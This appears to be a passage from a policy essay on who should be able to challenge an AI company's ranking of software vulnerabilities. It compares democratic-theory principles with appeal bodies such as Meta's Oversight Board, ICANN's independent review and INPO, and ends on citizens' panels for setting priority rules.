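One remedy is to count only serious effects. In *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, Mark Warren limits the principle to people's essential interests in self-development and self-determination. A patient who misses treatment because attackers have shut down a hospital would probably qualify, but a shopper who waits ten minutes for a website wouldn't. Fung and Gray describe a more modest use of the principle as a "tripwire", which gives a reason to investigate when a decision harms someone's important interests and she has no influence over it. A rule that put clinic software last every month would set off the tripwire, though the principle alone wouldn't determine how the rule should change.

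*Defining the demos* proposes limiting what decision-makers may do to others instead of giving everyone affected a vote. For example, a finder might have to review any suspected flaw in life-support software within a week. This rule would protect even patients who had never heard of the finder. But someone would still have to notice when the finder broke the rule, and the people at risk have the most reason to complain.

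### A say for those whom a power binds

The main rival, the all-subjected principle, gives a say only to people who have to obey. Lagerspetz's example is Olympe de Gouges, who argued during the French Revolution that if women could go to the scaffold, they should be able to enter the legislature. The blogger's notes on Goodin illustrate the difference between the two principles with a national fishing quota, which binds only that country's fishermen but affects everyone who fishes.

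It is usually easier to look up whom a law binds than to trace whom it affects, but the all-subjected principle fits software flaws badly because a company's ranking doesn't order anyone to do anything. CISA's June directive does give orders, but only to federal civilian agencies, so on a strict reading those agencies could object to it and hospitals couldn't. Among the parties to a company's ranking, the maintainer comes closest to being bound. No law enforces Anthropic's deadline, but if a maintainer ignores it, Anthropic may publish the flaw anyway.

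The principle also does not reliably keep the number of claimants small. In a chapter of Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), Goodin observes that states claim the right to prosecute foreigners abroad for counterfeiting their currency or planning terrorism. Many people are therefore subject to the laws of countries they have never visited. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) conclude that even the best account of subjection has serious difficulties, and suggest treating the principle as part of the all-affected principle. This seems right for software flaws, because a patient whose records thieves have copied is worse off whether or not anyone gave her a command.

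### Influence in proportion to stakes

If nearly everyone has a claim, some claims must count for more than others. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality*, propose that "power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes". They define a person's stake as the difference the decision makes to her interests, meaning her flourishing rather than her money or how strongly she feels about the issue. Under this principle, equal votes suit national elections because citizens' stakes are roughly equal. When stakes are very unequal, Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue, equal votes disrespect the people with most to lose by leaving them at the mercy of people who hardly care.

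For example, 1,000 firms might each lose 1 unit if a cloud tool has to wait for its patch, while 40 clinics might each lose 50 units if their records program has to wait. The cloud tool would be patched first, by 1,000 votes to 40, if each organization had one vote, but the records program would be patched first, by 2,000 to 1,000, if votes were proportional to losses.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove a more general result. Let I(x) measure how well a person's interests do under option x, and let f be a function that gives more weight to gains for people who are worse off. When the group chooses between x and y, each person's vote is weighted by the size of the difference between f(I(x)) and f(I(y)). If everyone votes for their own interests, x wins exactly when the total of f(I(x)) across everyone is higher than the total of f(I(y)). Because the option with the higher total always wins, weighted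 voting avoids the circular results that ordinary majority voting can produce.

To set the weights for a vote in triage, someone must already know how much each person would lose under each option. A triage team with that information could add up the losses itself and wouldn't need a vote. The theorem is therefore a better argument for letting people correct the estimates of their losses than for holding votes on patches. A clinic, for example, knows how long it can run on paper records, which the finder of a flaw probably doesn't know.

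Supporters of unequal influence also disagree about how to allocate it. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, would weight each person's vote separately for every decision. Their reasoning applies to three hospitals that vote separately on whether to bring forward each of three software fixes. Each hospital depends heavily on a different program and slightly prefers not to bring forward the fixes for the other two. With equal votes, each fix loses two to one. If the hospital that depends on a program has more than half the voting weight on its fix, all three pass.

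Goodin and Ana Tanasoca would instead give everyone the same total voting power to divide among the decisions that affect them. They worry that otherwise people with more property would get more votes. The same worry applies to a bank that runs hundreds of programs and so has a stake in hundreds of rankings. Angell and Huseby reply that having a large sum of money at stake doesn't necessarily mean having a strong interest, and that autonomy matters more to people who have little of it. They concede that some rich people would still have more influence overall. The reply works better if whoever measures stakes counts harm to patients and customers and ignores an organisation's assets.

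### Pettit's case for appeal as well as voting

These principles are mainly about who should help make a decision, whereas the philosopher Philip Pettit is more concerned with what people can do about a decision others have made. He argues in *Depoliticizing Democracy* (Pettit, 2004) that democracy is meant to ensure that government follows reasons the whole community accepts as relevant, and that voting can do only half of this.

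Elections push politicians to look for policies the public has reason to support. They are much worse at stopping policies that serve only a majority or a few well-connected insiders. To stop such policies, Pettit says, people who think a decision isn't in the common interest must be able to challenge it "with some prospect of success". In *Two-Dimensional Democracy, National and International* (Pettit, 2005), he adds that few of us would call a country a democracy if its elections were faultless but its courts weren't independent.

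He compares citizens to newspaper editors, because they can send back the laws that politicians write. An editor influences even the articles she never touches, because the writers know what she would reject. A finder that expected to answer to hospitals might likewise write a better priority rule before any hospital complained. This influence matters for software flaws because most of the people at risk will never bring a challenge.

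The courts, tribunals and ombudsmen that hear challenges must be separate from the people who made the decision, or people would not trust the result. Pettit would also reduce the need for appeals through consultation and firm limits on what officials may do. A hospital that helped write the severity criteria would have fewer objections later, but it would still need a way to raise them.

Pettit restricts the reasons that challengers can use. A group can't demand to be put first just because it wants to be, since nobody else has a reason to accept that. But he allows a group to complain that a policy would make life difficult for people who are poor or live in rural areas. A rural hospital could make that complaint about a rule that ranks software by its number of users.

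He was writing about governments, which face elections. The case for a right of appeal is arguably stronger against an AI company that ranks flaws, because voters can't remove it. The rural hospital was never the finder's customer, so the usual answer, that unhappy customers can leave, doesn't apply to it.

### Five claimants and one ranking

The differences between these principles are easier to see in a single case. An AI company has put a flaw in a records program at number 2,100. Five parties want to object:

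- the volunteer who maintains the program
- a rural hospital that runs it
- a patient of that hospital
- a company that sells a rival records system, and would prefer the flaw to stay unfixed
- a foreign water utility, whose controller has a flaw at number 2,600 in the same queue.

| Claimant | Could the ranking affect it? | Does the ranking bind it? | How much is at stake? | Has it a reason others should accept? |
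|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainer | Yes, in workload | Partly, through the deadline | A moderate amount | Yes, if reports arrive faster than one person can fix them |
| Hospital | Yes | No | A great deal | Yes, the danger to its patients |
| Patient | Yes | No | Her health and privacy | Yes |
| Rival | Yes, in sales | No | Little besides money | Only if it has evidence of a mistake |
| Water utility | Yes | No | A great deal if the town's supply could fail | Yes |

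All five have a claim under the broad all-affected principle, but at most one does under the all-subjected principle. Neither result is satisfactory, because the first counts the rival's lost sales as the same kind of claim as the patient's, and the second excludes the patient even if it includes the maintainer.

The rival is the best test of whether a principle can distinguish a serious claim from a merely selfish one. Warren's limit to essential interests would exclude the rival, and proportional influence would give it very little say. Pettit's approach is more useful because it separates the reason from the person who gives it. If the rival's engineers can show that the flaw is harmless, the finder should look at their evidence, whatever their motives, but give no weight to the rival's wish to embarrass a competitor.

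The foreign utility's position depends on who sets the order. If the US government sets it, the patient and the hospital's staff are subject to that government and can vote. The utility's customers abroad aren't subject to it and can't vote, so the all-subjected principle would leave them out, although their water is no less important. Pettit's account also starts from the citizens of a state and would need extending to cover these customers, whereas the all-affected and proportional principles already do.

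The hospital and its patient can want different things. The hospital might want a slower timetable so that it can install the patch over a quiet weekend, or might prefer that patients never hear about the flaw. The patient would rather have her records safe tomorrow. If the hospital speaks for her, some of what she wants may go unsaid. But counting both stakes in full would count patients' welfare twice, because their welfare makes up most of the hospital's stake.

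Proportionality is the most sensible of these principles for deciding whose losses should count most, and Pettit gives the best account of what a challenge should look like. Together they suggest that anyone with a serious interest or good evidence should be heard, but that changing the order should require more.

### What challengers need

A right to object is of little use to a clinic that can't find the other clinics, the decision-maker or the facts. In *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, Cohen and Suzor (2024) extend Pettit's ideas from governments to AI companies and name three conditions for public challenge: people must be able to organise, power must be divided, and information must come from more than one source.

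Cohen and Suzor note that existing routes for appealing automated decisions mostly serve individuals, although many people can't afford to bring a claim alone. Groups can share the cost and see patterns that no single member would notice. Cohen and Suzor would let groups help write the rules and take part in later disputes, and would grant standing by objective criteria instead of by invitation. Anthropic's consultation about expanding Glasswing included its partners, the security industry and maintainers. Under objective criteria, an association of rural hospitals could have joined without an invitation.

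Cohen and Suzor use "divided power" to mean many bodies, inside and outside a company, that are independent enough to check one another. They cite OpenAI, whose non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 without ever giving a clear and persuasive explanation, then gave way to pressure from staff and investors. They conclude that a check works badly if those who use it don't have to give reasons. They also warn that companies have disbanded or bypassed their own ethics boards, so people in oversight roles need protection from dismissal.

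Six outside firms already provide a partial check on Anthropic's pipeline by re-rating the findings they receive. This check would be more useful to a hospital if the firms could publish how often they disagree with Claude's ratings, and for what kinds of software.

Outsiders need independent information because a company that chooses what to publish also influences what they criticise. Cohen and Suzor suggest independent audits, public reports of incidents and something like freedom-of-information requests for companies. VulnCheck was able to audit Anthropic's ledger even though the records were limited, but outsiders can't do the same for flaws that Glasswing's partners find and fix privately.

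Kaminski and Malgieri (2025), in *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, find that newer American and European laws on data and AI increasingly call on organisations to consult the communities their systems affect. Many of these provisions are weak because they encourage consultation without requiring it, or leave out the details that would make it work. Kaminski and Malgieri want the law to give these communities a collective right to contest the output of AI systems already in use. They think a successful challenge should be able to change a system's design or whether it stays in use.

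A group right would suit a dispute over a priority rule, since the rule harms no hospital in particular. But the groups that Kaminski and Malgieri mostly discuss, such as neighbourhoods and minorities, already know they are groups, while the forty clinics that run the same records program may never have heard of one another. Someone would have to bring them together first, and an industry body such as Health-ISAC could do so more easily than a court.

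### What happened in 43 disputes over AI

In practice, organisations rarely invite people to challenge them. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, studied what happens when people demand changes from those who build or run AI systems. They searched a public database of AI incidents for words such as "protest" and "lawsuit", and added cases from the press and earlier research, which gave them 87 candidates. They kept only disputes in which identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable organisation, and stopped collecting when further cases added nothing new, which left 43 cases.

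The challengers were individuals who had suffered harm, public-interest groups, workers' and professional bodies, and regulators. Many disputes began with a single bad output, such as a wrongful arrest or a cut in benefits, and then widened to the system's design, its purpose or how the organisation ran it. Others were about infrastructure, as when residents opposed a data centre.

Organisations generally resisted, and Pi and colleagues sort their tactics into six types.

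| Tactic | Example |
|---|---|
| Denying responsibility | Air Canada called its chatbot a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions |
| Denying or playing down the harm | The robotaxi firm Cruise at first left out key details when it told regulators that its car had dragged a pedestrian |
| Restricting who can challenge, or where | Arkansas said that people whose home care it had cut must finish its own appeals before going to court |
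| Defending the algorithm | Arkansas officials called the same system "much more objective" than human assessors |
| Keeping it secret | Idaho claimed that its formula for Medicaid budgets was a trade secret |
| Conceding little, or late | Amazon continued a disputed practice while it appealed against a fine |

Someone who finds flaws could use most of these tactics, sometimes with good reason. The attacker is more to blame for a break-in than the company that ranked the flaw. Keeping an unpatched flaw secret also protects the public, while treating a benefits formula as a trade secret does not. But an outsider would find it hard to tell such reasons from excuses.

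Some challengers won quickly. In 2020, Stanford University used an algorithm to decide which of its staff would get COVID-19 vaccines first, and Britain used one to grade school-leavers. Both backed down within the year. In each case, it was obvious what the harm was and who had caused it, and an easy alternative was available. Other wins were partial. Arkansas restored lost benefits but resisted an audit. The company Character.AI restricted minors' access to its chatbots while the families' lawsuits were still in progress and none had brought an individual remedy.

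Disputes over which flaws to fix first will usually lack the conditions that led to quick wins. To help prevent an attack, a hospital has to object before it happens. Pi and colleagues found that challenges to expected harms tended to stall when they also threatened an organisation's core interests, even if the challengers were well organised and had public attention. If the hospital waits until it has been attacked, it will have better evidence, but it will be too late to protect its patients' records.

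The Idaho case suggests a way around this problem. When the state kept its formula secret, the people whose budgets it had cut stopped disputing the formula and argued instead that they had no fair chance to contest the cuts. This led to a 2017 settlement that required the state to replace the formula. A hospital that can't see the evidence about a flaw could similarly demand notice, reasons and a reply by a fixed date. But Idaho still hadn't fully carried out the settlement by 2026, so a hospital should also ask who will check that changes are made.

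The study can't show how often challenges succeed, because Pi and colleagues chose cases for their variety and relied on public sources. They would have missed private complaints, whether the company settled or ignored them.

### Losers, lobbies and people who never find out

Critics can object that a ranking always has losers. If reviewers can check only 500 of 3,000 flaws, 2,500 will wait however fair the procedure is, and every successful appeal pushes someone else down. An unlimited right to complain about a low rank would therefore be pointless. Supporters can reply that a low rank isn't itself a grievance, but that a hospital has one if it is ranked 2,100th because of a factual mistake or a rule that nobody could justify to it. Whoever hears the complaint should also consider the operators that would lose their places, since they won't be there to argue. Pettit's account also allows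 drawing lots among equally urgent flaws, if people have good reasons to accept that procedure.

Those who stay low in the order can also benefit from knowing their place in it. A hospital facing a three-month wait for a fix can take the program off the internet or have staff watch it more closely, but only if someone tells it about the wait.

A more troubling objection is that well-organised groups will win most of the challenges. Pettit himself warns that a few people with a lot to lose organise more easily than many people with a little to lose each. This could help forty clinics against a million users of a cloud tool, but it could also help a large bank, which has a lot to lose and can use its lawyers to bring challenges. Cohen and Suzor report that technology companies pay more attention to groups that bring in revenue. They also cite research showing that the same well-connected participants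 kept dominating online participation schemes in Madrid and Taiwan.

But refusing to hear challenges wouldn't remove that influence. Glasswing's partners asked for confidentiality and got it, and a congressman's letter reached Anthropic when a clinic's might not have. A formal procedure at least leaves a record of who asked for what. The body that runs it could publish the success rates of large and small operators, pay for technical help for those that can't afford it, and regularly check a random sample of low-ranked flaws that nobody has complained about. Random checks would help badly organised operators the most, because those operators wouldn't have to do anything. Rich operators would probably still win more than their share, but readers could measure the gap from the published rates.

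The last objection is that most people never learn that a finder ranked their software low. Before a patch exists, telling every operator would risk telling attackers. The obvious answer is to let representatives object for them. Pettit (2024) describes independent campaign groups, inspectorates and citizens' assemblies as bodies that "go proxy for the citizenry". In the disputes that Pi and colleagues studied, public-interest groups acted for whole populations when the harm was too diffuse for any individual to bring a case. A representative for small hospitals could see the rankings in confidence and object for hospitals that knew nothing about them.

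Lagerspetz points out that people take part through a representative only if they can authorise that representative. A patients' advocate picked by a company may improve its decisions, but the patients still have no say. Hospitals could fairly easily elect a representative through an industry body. Patients are harder to reach, so an existing patients' association is probably the best available substitute.

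Secrecy makes it hard to judge a representative's work while a flaw is being fixed, but most of the need for secrecy ends once operators have installed the patch. The representative could then publish which rankings she challenged and which she accepted. If the clinics' flaw had stayed at number 2,100 for four months without an objection from her, the hospitals could ask her why and elect someone else.

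## The view that an independent body should hear challenges

Some people would send challenges to a body that neither AI companies nor governments control. If an AI company heard objections from a representative for small hospitals, it would be judging its own ranking. If a government heard them, its officials might want to leave a flaw unfixed so they could use it for spying, or to have banks' software fixed first. An independent body would fit Cohen and Suzor's call for divided power, but a company can also set up a reviewer that looks independent and changes very little.

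### Andrew Hall's plan for Glasswing

Andrew Hall, an academic who had a small part in designing the Oversight Board that reviews Meta's decisions, wants to turn Project Glasswing into a permanent body for the whole AI industry. He argues in Free Systems' *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?*, a newsletter essay, that it should have its own board, money and procedures, because rivals such as OpenAI are unlikely to join a club that Anthropic runs. He draws four conditions from the history of self-regulation:

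- Independent people with real expertise do the assessing.
- Companies pay a price for staying out.
- Membership is broad enough to prevent free-riding.
- Regulators, insurers or courts give the body's judgements weight.

Cloud providers could make it hard for companies to stay out by refusing to offer models that the body had not certified. Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products for safety, became hard to avoid in a similar way because building codes, insurers and retailers relied on its certificates. Hall suggests that the body could also draw on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive business practices. The commission could then act against a company that publicly accepted the body's rules and ignored them. The advertising industry's self-regulator has taken more than 120 compliance actions under such an arrangement.

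Hall warns that a badly designed version could become a cartel, with competitors begging for licences that Anthropic and other incumbents had reasons to withhold. When deciding which flaws to fix first, members could also favour those in their own products. *Policy Pulse* noted in May 2026 that the publication ProMarket had already questioned whether Glasswing's sharing of information and exclusion of non-members were legal under US antitrust law.

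Hall's conditions would help make companies obey the body, but they wouldn't let a hospital bring a case to it. A body could meet all four and still listen only to its members. A hospital can't sue under Section 5 either, because the commission enforces it. Hall was thinking mainly about tests of new models before release. A body that reviewed the order of repairs would need a fifth condition, that people outside the industry have standing to bring cases.

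### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta created the Oversight Board to review Meta's decisions about posts on Facebook, Instagram and, later, Threads. Users can appeal to the Board once they have exhausted Meta's own process, and Meta can also refer cases, according to the Oversight Board's *Improving how Meta treats people and communities around the world* (2024). The Board chooses which cases to hear. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) reports 558,235 appeals and 65 decisions that year, about one decision for every 8,600 appeals.

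Users whose cases the Board picks often succeed. Chala (2026), in *Platform Oversight in Practice*, examined 147 decisions from 2020 to 2025. In 60, Meta reversed itself without a full review after the Board took an interest. Another 72 had a full review and a clear result. The Board overturned Meta in 64% of those in English and 73% of those in other languages, a difference that could easily be chance. The Board doesn't choose cases at random, so these rates don't show that Meta gets most of its decisions wrong. But the 60 reversals suggest that a company may find its own mistakes when an outsider asks about them, and a finder of software flaws might do the same.

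An independent reviewer that chooses its cases must also set priorities. Bullying and harassment accounted for 22.3% of users' appeals to restore posts in 2024, the largest share of any policy, yet Chala found that Meta's Oversight Board rarely decided such cases. Three policies, on hate speech, dangerous organisations and incitement to violence, accounted for about 70% of the decided cases that had a policy label. The Board's choice is defensible, because one ruling on political speech can affect millions of people. A reviewer of software flaws that used the same standard would probably take up a challenge about Windows before one about a records program used by forty clinics.

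Meta must carry out the Board's rulings on single posts unless doing so could break the law, but it only has to respond, within 60 days, to the Board's recommendations about its rules. The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, a review of its first five years, says that Meta has implemented 75% of more than 300 recommendations. According to the annual report, however, by August 2025 published evidence confirmed that Meta had carried out 60 of 317 recommendations fully and 47 partly, about a third in all. Many others were in progress, or were things that Meta said it had done or was already doing. For software flaws, an independent body should have more power over priority rules than over single rankings, because changing a rule helps far more operators.

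Scholars and designers of the Board disagree about how binding even its rulings are. Hall credits it with real legal authority over Meta, but Douek (2024) argues in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* that its decisions "technically bind no one" and that it exists at the whim of its creator. By the Board's own account, Meta has so far kept its promise to obey the rulings. That is good evidence that Meta obeys when doing so is easy, but weaker evidence of what it would do if a ruling threatened its business.

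The other doubt is about the Board's funding. Meta pays for the Board through a trust and can't take back what it has committed. In 2024 it confirmed another $30 million, enough to last through 2027. Kate Klonick, a law professor who followed the Board's creation, says in Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong* that funding the Board for only a few years at a time makes its members less willing to push back. Platformer lists several scandals at Meta in 2025 on which the Board said nothing, including a policy that let chatbots engage in "sensual" roleplay with children. Paolo Carozza, one of the Board's co-chairs, agreed that it had room to speak more generally, and blamed its habit of behaving like a court.

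The Board has since become more outspoken. In October 2026, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) issued a statement, separate from any case, criticising Meta for removing an account of the "No Kings" protest movement before the US midterm elections and for restricting the advertising accounts of Brazil's president during an election. The Board is evidently willing to criticise Meta in public even though it depends on Meta's money. But the statement wasn't binding, so the co-chairs could only urge Meta to do better.

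### Open access without the evidence

Appeals Centre Europe takes far more cases and has less power over them. It is one of the bodies that people in the European Union can use to dispute social media decisions under the Digital Services Act. Complaining is free, and the centre doesn't pick its cases by importance. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026 and made over 10,200 decisions, which took 65 days on average. Platforms must engage in good faith but don't have to follow its decisions.

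When the centre could see the disputed material, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. In 72% of its decisions, the platform hadn't sent the material, so the centre found for the user by default. Many users were understandably frustrated, since platforms can ignore a default decision and users may get nothing from it.

A finder of flaws could also defeat a reviewer by withholding evidence, and it would have a better excuse, because details of an unpatched flaw are dangerous. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that an oversight body without guaranteed access can evaluate only what companies let it see. Guaranteed access therefore matters at least as much as who appoints the reviewers. Finders could also be penalized for failing to respond. For instance, a finder that sent no evidence within a week might have to give the disputed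 flaw the next free hour of human checking. Some other flaw would wait an hour longer, but that is a modest drawback for a rule that discourages withholding evidence.

### ICANN's test for who may complain

ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names, has a more court-like procedure called the Independent Review Process. Outside arbitrators decide whether ICANN has broken its own articles of incorporation or bylaws, by acting or by failing to act. ICANNWiki describes their decisions as intended to be final and binding.

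Claimants have won important cases. The domain seller Namecheap challenged ICANN's removal of price caps on .org and .info addresses, and the panel ruled the decision invalid (CircleID, *Removal of Price Caps for .ORG and .INFO Found Improper by IRP*, 2023). In a 2021 press release, the registry company Afilias announced that a panel unanimously found that ICANN had not handled Afilias's complaints about a rival fairly and openly. That case has a 2018 case number and was decided in May 2021. Claimants who lose may still benefit. BTW Media's *IRP Awards and the Cost of Making ICANN Listen* notes that a panel can ask who really made a decision and whether they considered the relevant facts, which puts the answers on record.

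Only someone "materially affected" can bring a claim under ICANN's independent review process. The arbitration centre that runs the cases, the ICDR, sets out the rules in *Interim Supplementary Procedures ICANN Independent Review Process*, which defines this as suffering harm "directly and causally connected to the alleged violation". The test suits a company that has lost a contract, but it would exclude most hospitals with a complaint about a ranking. Before an attack, a hospital faces a risk but has arguably suffered no injury. After an attack, the finder could say that the criminals caused the injury, or that the hospital should have had better defences.

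ICANN's bylaws avoid this problem by treating the Empowered Community, through which ICANN's member groups exercise their powers, as materially affected by everything the process covers. The bylaws also forbid ICANN to dispute the Community's standing. An association of hospitals could have the same automatic standing against a finder. It could then contest a priority rule before any member was attacked, even if no member knew about a secret flaw.

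The cost of a case would also keep small operators away. ICANN pays for the arbitrators and the administration, and refunds the claimant's filing fee when the case ends (ICANN, 2024). Even under similar rules, a rural hospital would probably need a lawyer, which is another reason to let an association bring the case.

### Nuclear operators and their inspectors

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends experts to inspect its members' plants and presses the members to improve. It has no appeals process, so a family living beside a plant cannot bring a case to it. Every nuclear utility in the United States joined INPO after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, because a meltdown at one plant would have turned the public against all of them.

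According to Hall, the industry's safety record improved markedly after INPO began work. Federal regulators also became stricter after the accident, so INPO was not the only cause. Still, its example is the best argument against insisting that everyone have standing to bring a challenge, because experts whom the industry listens to may protect the public without hearing from the public.

The comparison with AI companies is weak in one important way. Utilities feared that one accident would hurt them all. If criminals used a low-ranked flaw to break into a clinic, the public would probably blame the clinic or its software supplier, and most people would never hear that an AI company had ranked the flaw. Without a shared fear, AI companies have less reason to police one another on behalf of clinics.

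| Body | Who may bring a case | What it can order | How often it changes the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight Board | Users who have exhausted Meta's appeals, or Meta; the Board selects | The removal or return of a post | 64% to 73% of full reviews with a clear result |
| Appeals Centre Europe | People and organisations in the EU | Nothing binding | It disagrees in 59% of the cases it can examine, but platforms may ignore it |
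| ICANN's independent review | Anyone materially affected | A binding ruling on whether ICANN broke its own rules | Namecheap and Afilias both won |
| INPO | Nobody from the public | Improvements, mainly through pressure from the industry | It hears no challenges from the public |

### The funding scare at the CVE catalogue

A body can work independently from day to day and still depend on one government for its existence. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the CVE catalogue with money from CISA. EPSS relies on the catalogue's entries, so anything that interrupts the catalogue soon affects rankings too, even though the catalogue doesn't rank flaws itself.

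Funding for the catalogue nearly ran out in April 2025. CISA extended MITRE's contract by 11 months, and supporters of the catalogue set up a non-profit CVE Foundation so that it could continue outside the US government. In the EU, ENISA has been building a separate database, which was still a test version in May 2026. *Policy Pulse* reported that month that funding was stable and that the foundation was operating. It concluded that a US administration could no longer shut down the catalogue on its own.

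This is probably too optimistic. A foundation can offer to take over, but companies, governments and security tools around the world rely on the existing numbers and would all have to accept the replacement. Two competing catalogues could also give the same flaw different numbers, making it harder for a hospital to learn whether a warning concerned its software. Having several funders from the start, with money committed for years ahead, would be safer. An appeals body for rankings would need this even more than the catalogue does, because it would regularly annoy its funders.

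### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies have recently given some outsiders inside access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

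OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

These agreements partly address an earlier complaint by the Council on Foreign Relations that companies granted access one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. A resident assessor can follow a problem for months and notice things that a company wouldn't think to report. However, the assessor would lose this access if the contract with the company ended.

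The assessors inspect, but they have no duty to hear challenges. If a hospital wrote to METR about the ranking of flaw number 2,100, METR would have no duty to look into the ranking, and Anthropic would have no duty to change it. The agreements could still make later challenges stronger. For example, an assessor with access to the whole queue could check whether Claude underrates flaws in medical software and publish the error rate without naming any program. A hospital association could then use that rate as evidence if there were a body to hear its challenge.

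### Cheap discovery and the people who check

Independent review would also separate jobs that AI has combined. The Internet Governance Project's analysis of Glasswing starts with the market for "bug bounties", the rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. There, an independent researcher finds the flaw, a platform sorts the reports and the vendor writes the patch. Researchers had some bargaining power because few people could find serious flaws. Under Glasswing, Anthropic finds flaws, coordinates their disclosure and decides who can use the model.

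Finders are losing their power because flaws now cost so little to find. Anthropic's scan of OpenBSD took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50. The shortage of skilled people is now greatest in checking that patches work. The Internet Governance Project cites tests by Team Atlanta, a group of researchers who had AI agents write patches for 63 real crashes. Around 20% of the best agent's patches were wrong even though they passed every automated check. Some removed the symptom but not the cause, and others broke something else.

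The post includes the prompts that its sections answer, so a language model may have drafted much of it, but its main argument doesn't depend on who wrote it. It argues that when flaws are easy to find, vendors gain power because they know what their code is supposed to do, and coordinators gain power because they decide whose findings get scarce human attention. Small operators gain very little, since they were never paid to find flaws and usually can't verify a patch.

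This is a good reason to give the coordinator's job to someone other than the finder, or at least to let someone else review how the finder does it. In practice, though, the people best able to judge an appeal about a flaw could otherwise be checking flaws, and many of them work for AI companies and vendors.

The Internet Governance Project thinks AI may eventually verify patches too, which would ease the shortage. But it thinks people would still have to decide which flaws matter and what to fix first, because these "aren't technically solvable problems". If that is right, automated verification would make independent review of rankings easier to staff, but the review would still be just as necessary.

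### Capture, delay and narrow remits

Many critics expect the industry to capture any such body. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an expert body that would be funded by AI companies and answer to the US government. It would test advanced models before release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown, according to the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Calls for a U.S.-Led Global AI Watchdog*. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) quotes the analyst Nader Henein as saying that "self-regulation is not viable" and would lead to conflicts of interest.

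His criticism applies most strongly to a body whose members choose its judges. A compulsory levy on AI companies would be less dangerous than voluntary gifts, because no company could threaten to stop paying. Hospitals, utilities and maintainers could appoint some of the reviewers, who would serve a single fixed term so that they had no reason to please anyone to be reappointed. The companies would still have influence, because they would know more than everyone else. But under the present arrangement a finder already has full control over complaints about itself, since it answers them only if it chooses to.

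If the body answered to the US government, a foreign health ministry would have little reason to trust it, which is also a problem with government control. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Simon Chesterman and Wendy Hall (2026) call for an international agency because they don't want a few companies or powerful states to decide AI's future. ICANN's reviews show that a private organisation can accept binding arbitration of disputes that matter well beyond one country. An agency with many member governments would take much longer to build, and the hospitals need help with this year's queue.

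Delay is a more serious objection for single rankings. Platformer complained that the Oversight Board sometimes takes most of a year to decide a case. Even the Appeals Centre's 65 days is more than twice Anthropic's upcoming 30-day deadline for publishing serious flaws. The number of appeals would add to the delay. If only 1% of the 31,590 candidates that outside firms hadn't reviewed by November led to appeals, the body would face 316 cases, nearly five times as many as the Oversight Board decided in 2024. The Board has an expedited procedure for urgent cases but used it for only two decisions that year.

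The obvious reply is that the full panel should not review most rankings. A duty officer could consider new evidence about a single flaw, while the panel reviewed priority rules, which stay in force long enough for a slow ruling to be useful. The panel could also review a sample of individual cases to check whether a rule was working badly. Carozza similarly thinks the Oversight Board's cases matter mainly for what they reveal about wider problems.

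A narrow remit could make even a fast and honest reviewer useless. ICANN's panels ask whether ICANN followed its own articles and bylaws. If a finder correctly applied a rule that ranked software by number of users, a panel with the same remit would have to reject the rural hospital's complaint. The hospital could win only if the body's founding documents contained a standard that the rule might break, such as a duty to consider people who can't protect themselves. Somebody would have to write that standard and decide how much weight to give those people, and expertise in arbitration or software doesn't particularly qualify anyone to do that.

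## The view that citizens should set the priority rules

Some people would have ordinary citizens set the priority rule and leave experts to apply it, because how much a clinic's losses should count compared with a bank's is a question of values. In the earlier example of three invented flaws, citizens would decide whether victims who can't protect themselves should count double, and security analysts would estimate how likely an attack is.

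Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, makes a similar distinction among the decisions of US government agencies. Some apply set criteria to individual cases, and others turn complex evidence into technical rules. But agencies also make value choices, on which reasonable people disagree even when the scientists agree. Caputo argues that these choices need democratic approval, which no technical system can supply, however capable it is. He warns of "values laundering", in which an AI system makes a moral choice look like a neutral calculation. For example, a model's severity ratings could hide the choice between fixing a hospital's software first and fixing a bank's.

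Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, suggest the same division of labour for high-stakes fields such as healthcare and aviation, with communities shaping the overall values and specialists guiding the technical details. Values and technical details are hard to separate in practice. Measuring losses in dollars instead of cancelled operations would move most clinics down the list, even though it looks like a technical choice. Citizens would need to see how each measure changed the order before they could judge that measure.

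### From a lottery to a recommendation

A citizens' panel is a group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, who hear evidence and recommend a decision or rule. Organisers typically write to thousands of randomly chosen people, then draw a group from those who accept so that it resembles the population in age, income and region. One Project's *How to Make AI*, an advocacy text, compares the members to voluntary juries. Experts brief them, and trained facilitators run the discussions.

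A panel on software flaws might have 60 members who meet over four weekends. They would first hear from a maintainer, a bank, a rural hospital and a water utility. Then they could look at how each possible rule would have ordered several hundred flaws that operators had already patched. Finally, they would vote on a rule and publish their reasons, including those of the members who disagreed.

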